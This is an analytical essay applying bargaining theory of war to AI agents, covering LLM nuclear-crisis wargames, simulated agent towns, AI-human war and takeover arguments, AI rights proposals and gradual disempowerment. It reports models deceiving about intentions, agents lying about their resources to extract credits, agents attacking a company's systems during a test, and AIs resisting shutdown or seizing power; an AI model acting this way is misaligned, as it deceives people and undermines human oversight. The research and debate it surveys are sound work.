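Suppose A does not know whether B's losses from fighting would be 0.15 or only 0.02. The weaker B would let A have up to 0.75, the tougher B only up to 0.62. If A demands 0.62, either B accepts. If A demands 0.75, the weaker B accepts but the tougher B fights, which is worth only 0.5 to A. The larger demand gives A more on average if A thinks the chance of facing the weaker B is above 48%. A rational A may therefore knowingly risk a fight that neither side wants. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* call this a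 risk-return trade-off.

The tougher B can't prevent the fight by announcing that it is tough, because the weaker B would say the same. But if A could read B's code, B might be able to prove its toughness. Once tough agents routinely let others read their code, A could infer that an agent that refused was probably weak.

Language models are harder to inspect than simple programs. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions. A could run a copy of B and see which offers it accepts, but the copy might recognise the test and bluff. B would also have to prove that it was running the same model it had shown A.

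Some strengths disappear when an agent reveals them. If B knows of a flaw in A's software, describing the flaw to prove this would let A repair it. Machines may therefore become better than states at showing what terms they would accept, but not much better at showing what they could do in a fight.

### Inability to commit

Even two sides that know everything about each other may fight if there is an advantage to attacking first, because that advantage can give one of them a reason to break a deal. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, with the same costs as before. A expects 0.65 from attacking, so it needs a share of at least 0.65. B expects 0.40 from attacking, so it won't let A have more than 0.60. No share satisfies both, which happens whenever the advantage of striking first, here 0.30, exceeds the combined costs, here 0.25.

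Speed could make this worse if one agent can disable another before it responds, or help if agents can detect attacks at once and switch to backups in time. The balance between attack and defence probably matters more than speed. However, fast machines would leave their owners less time to stop a fight that started by mistake.

A shift in power can also make a promise worthless, and agents that copy themselves might gain power very quickly. Suppose the computing capacity is worth 1 in each of three years, the winner of a fight keeps it for the whole period, and B loses 0.15 by fighting, whether or not it wins. A would win with probability 0.6 this year, but with probability 0.95 from next year because it will have many more copies. From then on A can take everything, since B's chance of winning would be too small to justify a fight. B gets at most 1 if it keeps the peace, even if A gives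 it the entire capacity this year, but it gets 0.4 × 3 − 0.15 = 1.05 on average if it fights now.

B therefore attacks, although both would prefer a lasting 60:40 split. That would give A 1.8 instead of the 1.7 it expects from fighting, and B 1.2 instead of 1.05. But A can't promise to respect the split once it is stronger.

Machines might be able to make such promises. For example, A could hand control of the computers to a neutral program that neither side can change. But a promise written into one agent's code does not bind copies that lack that code, and the agent's operator may be able to rewrite it. A deal would have to cover every copy that could act for A, which raises the counting problem that Arbel and colleagues describe.

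Economists have known since the 1980s how mutual inspection could produce cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose two owners submit programs that can read each other's text before they play. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays. If both owners submit it, the programs cooperate, and an owner who submits anything else gets betrayed. The scheme is fragile, because one extra space in either text would make both programs betray. Later versions allow different programs to cooperate if each can prove that the other will. Hammond and colleagues note that many results on transparency and commitment are still theoretical.

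Copies of one model might cooperate without reading each other's code. An agent could reason that its opponent thinks as it does and will probably make the same choice. Suppose each agent scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer scores 5 and its victim 0. If the opponent makes the same choice with probability r, cooperating scores 3r on average and betraying scores 5 − 4r. Cooperation is better when r exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and critics argue that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so betrayal still scores higher whatever the other has decided.

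### Stakes that cannot be divided

Two agents may both want sole control of a server, and half control may be worth nothing to either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, points out that they could still settle the matter by drawing lots. A draw that gives A a 60% chance of the server is worth 0.6 to A, which is within the range that both prefer to fighting. One side could also pay the other, or they could share control.

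Machines should be good at settling disputes over things that can't be divided. They can copy a file that both want, take turns on a server second by second, and use cryptography to draw lots without trusting each other. Copying doesn't help if each wants to be the only one with the file. Drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, and a loser that can still fight for the server may do so. The dispute is then another commitment problem, because neither machine can bind itself to accept a loss.

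### Threats made early

The ability to commit can also cause fights. In the original example, suppose A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets at least 0.74. B does best to accept, because the remaining 0.26 is slightly more than the 0.25 it expects from fighting. B could do the same to A by committing first to fight unless it gets at least 0.49. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, perhaps before they know what the other has done. If both make these commitments, their demands add up to 1.23, more than the 1 available, and they have to fight.

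Fast machines that can reliably bind themselves could be especially prone to such races. They might commit within moments of meeting, or their owners might build in the commitment beforehand. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control. With less control, people may also be unable to withdraw a threat that rests on a mistake.

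Commitments can also protect an agent. If everyone knows that B will never give in to threats, threatening it is pointless. But this works only if A learns of B's policy before making its own commitment.

A shared idea of a fair deal would reduce the danger further. In this example, a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 splits the saving from not fighting equally, giving A 0.625 and B 0.375. If both agents followed this rule and agreed on p and the costs, their demands would be compatible.

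### Language models in nuclear crises

None of this shows that today's agents bargain rationally. To test how models behave in a crisis, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

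In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents made GPT-5.2's already extreme choices worse.

Misrepresentation was common. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it went further than announced in 60% to 70% of cases. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint so reliably that its opponents could escalate with little risk, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons every time.

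Payne attributes this change to time pressure. One possible reason is that a player can't be punished for what it does on the last turn, so neither side can rely on the other's promise of restraint. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

Playing against a copy did not reliably lead to peace. Two copies of Claude finished their game in 7 turns after a rapid nuclear escalation. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

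The design of the games probably made the models more aggressive. In one scenario, the attacker's instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited it when it escalated. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the models' talk of exploiting a reputation for unpredictability came from the people who wrote them. Every game produced a winner, which left little room for a settlement that both players could regard as a success. Payne adds that the models' training data includes Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, so the models were probably also imitating that writing.

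Earlier studies had found that models tended to escalate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let each of five models run eight invented nations, and all five escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

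Models appear less aggressive when they answer separate questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Gemini chose to use them most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

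Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts games with at least one nuclear use, and each game gave the players many chances. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If each player used nuclear weapons 1.9% of the time, independently of earlier events, about 45% of games would include at least one use. The models, the scenarios or the way players respond to each other could explain the rest of the gap.

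When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though the situations were otherwise identical. It therefore makes little sense to describe how willing a model is to use nuclear weapons in general, without specifying the question.

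### Emergence AI's five towns

The company Emergence AI gave its agents much more freedom. Its *Emergence World* describes five simulated towns with ten residents each, which ran for 15 days in the spring of 2026. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Every town had the same jobs, rules and starting conditions.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper from the company, describes the rules. Every resident started with three credits and constantly lost energy. Recharging cost credits, which residents earned mainly by presenting their achievements and winning other residents' votes. They could also give credits away or steal them. They could punch one another and set fire to buildings, although these acts were crimes under the rules. Proposals passed with 70% approval and could change the rules or remove a resident.

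| Model | Crimes | Residents left out of 10 | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Residents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | All died within about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crimes were still increasing at the end |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 | Crimes levelled off after seven residents had died |

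A resident died only if its energy ran out or the others voted to remove it, so no resident could kill another by attacking it. The town with the most crimes had no deaths, while everyone in the GPT-5-mini town died after only two crimes because they failed to do what they needed to survive. In the Grok town, theft and constant quarrels may have kept residents from recharging, but neither publication establishes how much this contributed to the deaths.

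Emergence AI says it ran each set-up "several times" but doesn't give the number, and it reports one representative run of each. It says the overall outcome was similar each time but the figures varied. The published figures are also inconsistent. In the mixed town, the breakdown by resident adds up to 237 crimes, not 352, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to a resident called Flora in one place and 56 in another.

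The instructions partly encouraged the violence. Residents had a need for influence, and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, though they then said that physical violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and in the Grok town this resident was involved in the first recorded exchange of punches. But the role alone does not explain the crime, since the Claude town also had a conflict mediator and had no crimes. In the mixed town, the conflict mediator, played by Gemini, committed only three of the crimes.

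Claude's town was peaceful, but some residents lied about how many credits they had. Akkil and colleagues checked residents' statements against the record of credits and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty. Typically, a resident that still had credits told several others that it had none left and would shut down unless they sent one. The other towns had fewer confirmed cases. Like Fearon's states, these residents had private information about their resources and a reason to misrepresent it, but here this led to fraud rather than fighting.

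### Whether bad neighbours corrupted good agents

In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini residents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. Kade, which ran on Claude, lost its home twice to Flora's fires, then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues present Kade's offences as an example of "normative drift", in which agents adopt the norms of those around them.

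Retaliation explains the episode at least as well. Kade attacked only the resident that had burned down its home, and nobody in the Claude town had given it a similar reason to attack. If Kade had picked up a norm of stealing, it should also have stolen from residents who had done nothing to it.

Grok's behaviour changed more, with offences falling from 4.6% of its actions in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained it. Grok may also have met fewer opponents who hit back, since in its own town one punch often led to another. The comparison rests on only three residents, so their jobs could also have made a difference.

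The mixed town had a means of enforcing its rules, but used it against the worst offenders only after dozens of fires. According to Huxiu, residents voted four to one to expel Flora and Mira, who had declared themselves romantic partners. Flora voted against the proposal, but Mira cast the deciding vote in favour.

### What simulated violence can show

The towns are most useful for comparing models. All of them had the same invitations to violence, so these can't explain why Gemini's residents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude's committed none. But Akkil and colleagues mostly used cheaper versions of the models to save money, and they say the companies' best models might behave differently.

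A simulation is much worse at predicting how often agents would attack one another in real use. A punch in the town is a command that changes a few numbers in a database, and a model may issue it for the same reason it would write a fight into a crime story. But a model could also mistake a real system for a game, so recognising a fictional setting does not make it safe. The agents that attacked a real company in July 2026 were taking a test at the time.

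Researchers could learn more by building Fearon's model into the simulation. They could give two agents something to divide, tell them the odds of winning a fight and what each would lose by fighting, and let them negotiate. In some runs they would hide one side's likely losses, and in others they would give an advantage to whoever strikes first or let the agents sign binding agreements. If fights broke out mainly when no deal could satisfy both sides, better means of inspection and commitment should prevent many of them. If agents often fought despite an obvious deal, their training or instructions would more likely be the cause, and better bargaining tools would not be enough.

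## Why machines might fight humans, and why they might not

In July 2026 agents attacked a company's computers, but they were trying to pass a test rather than to defeat humanity. A war between machines and people would take a good deal more. The argument that one could happen runs roughly as follows:

1. Many machines will share aims, or will be able to bargain their way to a common plan.
2. Those aims will clash with human control over the machines.
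3. Together, the machines will be able to do what none of them could do alone.
4. They will expect to gain more by fighting than by compromising.
5. So they will fight.

All four premises have to be true of the same machines at the same time, and each faces a serious objection.

### Objections to the premises

Machines might not share aims, because they might take their owners' side. If two rival countries each ran a million agents that did what their owners wanted, any war between them would have machines and people on both sides. Owners can divide machines in peacetime too. At Edge Esmeralda, for example, each agent worked for one resident.

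This is a good objection if the machines are obedient, but the argument concerns machines that have acquired other goals. Such machines have no reason to stay loyal to an owner, though they also have little reason to be loyal to each other. A machine that wants to find prime numbers and one that wants to win at chess both need to stay switched on, but each would rather let the other take the risk of resisting, and they may compete for the same computers. Copies of the same model are the most likely exception, and rival owners may well be relying on such copies, since a few families of models run most products.

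Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, discusses a related objection, that machines have no government to organise a war. He thinks they could build one in steps, first going on strike against the companies that employ them, then pooling money, forming police forces and collecting taxes. He adds that they may not need a government, because most wars today are civil wars, and loosely coordinated guerrillas can disrupt a state. But strikes and taxes are hard to hide, so people would probably have time to bargain or intervene.

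Machines might resist human control because a machine can usually achieve more of any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources. But an agent may care only about finishing its current task, and developers can train it to accept being shut down. Companies, however, are trying to build agents that pursue goals over long periods, and training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend.

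Working together, the July agents reached some milestones that one agent probably could not have, but they missed their main goal. Copies also share weaknesses, so a false belief or software flaw that stops one may stop them all. People would still run the power stations and chip factories, and would have machines of their own.

Much depends on the fourth premise, because even a powerful group of machines with hostile aims might prefer a deal. Fearon's reasoning implies that some settlement should suit both sides better than a destructive fight. Goldstein gives three reasons why people and machines might fail to reach one. They may disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. A deal may not survive a change in their relative power. They may also lack any obvious limit that both would respect. Human enemies sometimes spare civilians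 or stop at a border because each side has civilians and borders. Machines may have neither, so Goldstein suggests that people could give them territory.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, study the choice between fighting and peace as a game. The players are "humans" and "AIs", and the AIs are roughly as capable as people but have goals that conflict with theirs. Each player can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack need not involve weapons, since it includes shutting AIs down or retraining them to have different goals. An AI attack is anything that would stop people from pursuing theirs. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

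| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Both also have reason to strike first and as hard as possible, because the model assumes that attackers have an advantage over defenders and that a weakened opponent could regroup.

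Humans have a motive for conflict partly because the law treats AIs as property. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. But if the AI retaliates, everyone bears the risk, not only the owner.

Salib and Goldstein say that the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If war destroyed so much that a successful surprise attack brought only 2,500, leaving a peaceful opponent alone would be better than attacking it, and peace could last. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes this condition explicit in a game where humans choose whether to trust an AI or act against it first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Conflict is the only stable outcome if the AI expects at least as much from confrontation as from peace. Such games can't show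 that the condition holds for real machines.

### How rights are meant to change the game

Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would not deter these AIs, because they already expect to be shut down and have nothing left to lose. Giving them rights could change that.

A right not to be deleted can prevent war only if exploiting AIs is worth enough. People would still exploit AIs under this rule, but to make obedience better than rebellion, they would have to leave AIs more than the 1,000 they would get from a war. Exploitation is worth 5,000 in total, so people could give AIs 1,500 and keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. But if the total were 3,999, giving AIs even 1,000 would leave people with 2,999. People would then do better to leave AIs alone, and the AIs would attack. AIs might also doubt the promise, since people would gain by breaking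 it.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. Property rights let AIs keep what they earn, and the right to sue makes it harder for people to extort it from them.

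In the model, each small exchange gives both sides 3. An attack yields 5,000 but can happen only once, whereas exchanges can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained 5,001. Helbing hoped that machines would discover the benefits of cooperation, but his account lacked a reason for each machine not to cheat, which enforceable contracts would provide.

Peace is still not certain. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AIs the rights early, while people could still easily control them without doing so. AIs could then see that people had given up something valuable in order to cooperate.

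### What critics answer

The model requires trade to last a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But more exchanges may not be enough if, after each one, there is a small chance that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. If that chance is above 0.06%, the expected earnings from trade stay below 5,000, however long both sides intend to continue. Larger gains from each exchange would solve the problem, so the result depends on how much people have to offer.

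A foreseeable end to trade is a greater threat to peace. A side considering an attack weighs only the trade still to come. Once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remain, it gains more by attacking a peaceful partner than by trading. The partner can foresee this and attack slightly earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier point, back to the present. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a version of this objection, and Salib agreed that a predictable war is a reason to fight now. But he pointed out that countries mostly behave as if trade could go on indefinitely. For example, the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources, but buying the country's coffee costs less.

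Trade could continue even if AIs were better than people at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do them, because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that valued prime numbers above everything might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its chips to find primes. This works if the AI is short of chips, which people can live without. But Salib and Goldstein accept that if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would have a strong incentive to take the energy and let people starve.

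Trade also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI could clean a server itself using a dollar's worth of chip time, it would not pay a person more than a dollar to do it, even if a dollar were too little to live on. Filan also raised the problem of wages, and added that explaining a task to a person might take more effort than the person's work was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen.

Sufficiently powerful machines would have no reason to trade. Goldstein says his kind of model doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, his introduction to the argument on the forum LessWrong, remarked that working out how ants might negotiate with humans looked like a small part of the ants' problem. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also warns that people can't enforce an equilibrium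 once machines surpass them. Salib and Goldstein concede this for the most powerful machines, but argue that an AI would have to be very powerful before it had nothing to fear from war and nothing to gain from trade.

Rights might help AIs reach that level, since they could spend their earnings on weapons or on improving themselves. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, and would not give AIs a right to privacy or to copy themselves. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give each AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. This would undermine part of Salib and Goldstein's scheme, in which AIs obey the law because they could lose what they own.

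Some experts fear that any such rights for AIs would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that human rights often conflict, and that the law could balance an AI's rights against human safety as it balances people's rights against one another.

It also matters that the game has only two players. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with identical goals would act as one if they could coordinate. But if there were many kinds of AI, one could start a war that most of the others did not want. People would then have to punish that AI without making the others believe they would be punished next.

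### When one side is growing stronger

A side that is growing stronger can't easily promise to hold back later, and AIs are improving much faster than people. Whether this leads to war depends on how far the balance of power will shift. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would take the remaining 80%. If people's chance of winning will soon fall from 80% to 20%, fighting now would get them 64% of the original resources on average, while a later deal would leave them at most 36%.

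More generally, if we ignore what people would receive in the meantime, they gain by attacking early when their chance of winning will fall by more than 25 percentage points. That threshold is the 20% that the war destroys divided by the 80% that it leaves. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities for this sort of reason. In the example, a deal would still be possible if a cap kept the fall to 20 points.

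People might not regard switching off a weak AI system as an attack, since it is a routine business decision. But an AI that foresaw its shutdown would have a reason to act first.

Trade might make things worse by speeding up the change in power. Filan imagined sending an AI some chips in exchange for medical treatment, and the AI then using them to get better at war. A machine's promise of restraint may also not last, because developers regularly replace their models and a successor with different goals would not have made the promise. Human promises are similarly weak, since a later government could take away rights that an earlier one granted.

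States face the same problem with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that a country might attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Such a war between humans could start before any machine was able to decide whether to fight.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control without a war, even if no machine aimed to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until the loss became an existential catastrophe. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines took over these roles, people would keep their formal rights but lose much of the leverage that protects those rights.

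Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half of all workers, spread evenly across the pay scale, would cost it 30% of its revenue. If machines did most of the work and wage taxes brought in only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Workers' loss of influence in one area could also weaken their influence in others. Firms that no longer needed workers could use their profits to influence politics, and a government that no longer needed workers' taxes would have less reason to stop them.

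This argument doesn't need machines to share aims or prefer fighting, so most objections to the argument for war don't apply to it. A different objection is that people would notice what was happening and vote to stop it while their votes still counted. But a country or firm that kept people in charge might fall behind rivals that didn't, so each could have a reason to continue even if all of them disliked the result.

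Another objection is that well-designed AIs would look after their users' interests and warn them. That would help, but agents can each serve their own user faithfully and still harm the community, as happened with Edge Esmeralda's shared computing credits. The owners of the machines might instead keep their influence while everyone else lost theirs. That would be extreme inequality between people rather than the disempowerment of humanity, though the difference might matter little to most people.

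*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. The criticism is fair because AI companies depend on investors, customers and stable electricity supplies, which a severe social crisis could disrupt. But it is weaker if people lose influence while the economy is doing well, since nothing would interrupt investment.

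Trade with AIs might keep the peace but still leave people with little say in how the world is run. In Salib and Goldstein's model, both sides grow richer, but nothing prevents AIs from eventually owning most of the wealth.

### The dispute of November 2026

Some people think humanity should deliberately hand certain decisions to machines. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions, so it is unclear how common the view is there. She also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over "life-critical" decisions to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people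 would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Supporters of handing decisions over to machines draw a comparison with driverless cars. They argue that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. The comparison works best for decisions with an agreed measure of success. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and anyone can count them. No similar count would settle how to distribute wealth. Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" imagined AI systems doing this in one possible future economy, perhaps on the basis of human values.

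Leaders at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, but Axios stood by its report. He also accused rival executives of talking about human control without substantially changing what they were building.

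Altman and Amodei take similar public positions on whether AI should govern, both saying that people should remain in control. The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Officials could let AI assess every benefit claim, draft every regulation and plan every budget. Each of these is a task, but together they are much of what a government does. Amodei does set some limits on automating tasks. He said that people should keep meaningful supervision over AI that builds the next generation of AI, because AI capabilities could otherwise advance faster than people could control.

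### Whether models favour AIs over people

If machines are going to make more decisions, it matters whether they treat people fairly. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) adapted a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive similar applications under different names. Language models had to choose between two items, such as products or scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model.

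The models mostly chose the item with the machine-written description. When GPT-4 had written it, they did so 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. This could mean that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions, so the researchers also asked a small group of people to choose, who picked the machine-written version 36% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 58% for films. The gap between models and people was much larger for products than for papers or films.

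Laurito and colleagues call this implicit discrimination against humans and worry that it could push human workers out of markets where AIs make the choices. But the models chose between texts without knowing who wrote them, so someone who had a chatbot rewrite an advertisement would get the same advantage as an AI seller. The immediate losers would be people who can't or won't use AI to write.

The bias also doesn't seem to come from each model preferring its own text. If it did, each model would choose its own text more often than other models chose it. If GPT-4 and Claude both chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones 80% of the time and Claude's 70% of the time, GPT-4's descriptions would just be more appealing to models in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested for self-preference in the study's data and found no detectable effect. Earlier work by Arjun Panickssery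 and colleagues did find that models favour their own writing when they evaluate it, so the answer may depend on the task. A taste that all models share could still harm people, because they couldn't avoid it by switching to another company's model.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) comes closer to testing loyalty. It builds on the psychologist Henri Tajfel's 1970 finding that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In a simulation, agents also favoured their own group when dealing with other agents. They held back this bias when they believed they were dealing with humans, but not when they were unsure. Training may have taught the models to be considerate towards people, but that would help only when an agent can tell it is dealing with a person. This may often be difficult online, where people and agents use the same channels.

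*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often when giving advice, and overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for similar jobs in other fields. Enthusiasm for AI in the training text could explain these results, which are weak evidence about how a model would treat another machine.

None of these experiments required a model to give up anything for another AI at a person's expense. The July agents helped one another at two companies' expense, but most of them expected to benefit themselves. So far, the evidence that models share tastes is stronger than the evidence that they would side with each other against people.

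## What human societies can and cannot tell us

People who expect machines to have religions or wars often reason from human history. Ridley, for instance, expected connections between machines to matter because trade and specialisation had mattered so much to early humans. The argument from analogy runs as follows:

1. Human groups with certain features develop cultures, religions and wars.
2. Networked machines share those features.
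3. So networked machines will develop cultures, religions and wars.

The first premise is roughly true, but it is hard to say which features are responsible. Nobody has observed a human society without death or families, so we don't know what one would be like. The second premise is easier to check. If it is false, machines might still go to war for reasons of their own, but human history would give us little reason to expect them to.

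### Death, hunger and time

Mortality limits how long people will support a war. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. Machines with backups might not have this limit. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines two powers that could each destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of their own members to retaliation. This would be a disaster for people, but copied minds that cared only about a shared cause might accept it, because they could replace their losses once they had new hardware. Today's agents are not so indifferent to losing a copy. In July 2026, one called off a dangerous experiment to protect its own task, although many copies would have carried on without it.

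Bodily need gives people purposes that nobody assigned them. In another answer to Edge, *Is Anyone In Charge Of This Thing?*, Christian (2015) traces the apparent purpose of living things to the constant adjustments that keep them alive. Need also affects when people fight. Economists who studied 41 African countries found that a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by half, perhaps because poor people have less to lose by joining a rebellion. This explanation does not apply to agents, because they do not go hungry and their files survive a power cut.

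Agents can still compete for resources because they need them for their tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. They soon flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

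Human tempers take time to cool, so a delay can change how people respond. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found in 2011 that people accept many more low offers if they have to wait about ten minutes before answering. An AI agent that waits ten minutes reads the same text, so the delay should make little difference unless somebody adds to the text. Cooling-off periods between machines could still be useful, mainly because they would give the machines' owners time to step in.

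### Memory, copying, owners and human text

People are more generous when others will know about it. In an experiment that Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski published in 2000, people gave more often to those who had been generous to someone else. This effect can carry over to agents only if their software records who has been generous and shows them that record, as it did in the donor game. Many agents have no such record, and Anthropic describes them as entering the market with "no colleague who remembers them".

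Operators can also edit an agent's memory, which has no human equivalent. Shulman suggests that two rival powers could admit each other's AI inspectors without fear of spying if they regularly returned the inspectors to an earlier saved state. A group may still hold information that its members have lost. In the July incident, according to METR, resetting an agent's container would have returned its memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board.

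Exact copying removes much of the benefit of asking a crowd. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that 787 people at a livestock show had guessed the weight of an ox, and that the middle guess was within 1% of the truth. Crowds are accurate in this way only if their members make different mistakes, and copies often make the same ones. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of a program. When other agents had to write stories on any subject, several in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If the errors of any two guessers have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 guesses is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

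Elinor Ostrom's findings about shared pastures and fisheries are harder to apply to AI agents because the agents have owners. The communities that managed these resources for generations could usually make their own rules without an outside authority overturning them. Few groups of agents have that freedom, since an operator can rewrite their instructions or erase their message board. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) therefore describes Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AIs.

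Training on human text is the one feature on the list that makes machines resemble people, but people themselves behave differently from one society to another. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum across fifteen small societies. Each player had grown up in one society, but a language model learns from the writing of many, so its offer may depend on which writing its instructions lead it to imitate. There may be no single human group whose behaviour predicts it. Text also conveys people's reactions without the causes of those reactions, so a model can write convincingly about the fear of death whether or not it faces anything like death.

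### Why shared code is not kinship

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained why animals sometimes help their relatives at their own expense. A gene for helping can spread if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. The relatedness r measures how much likelier the two are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. An animal that gives up one offspring to help a sibling spreads the gene if the sibling gains more than two, while a cousin would have to gain more than eight.

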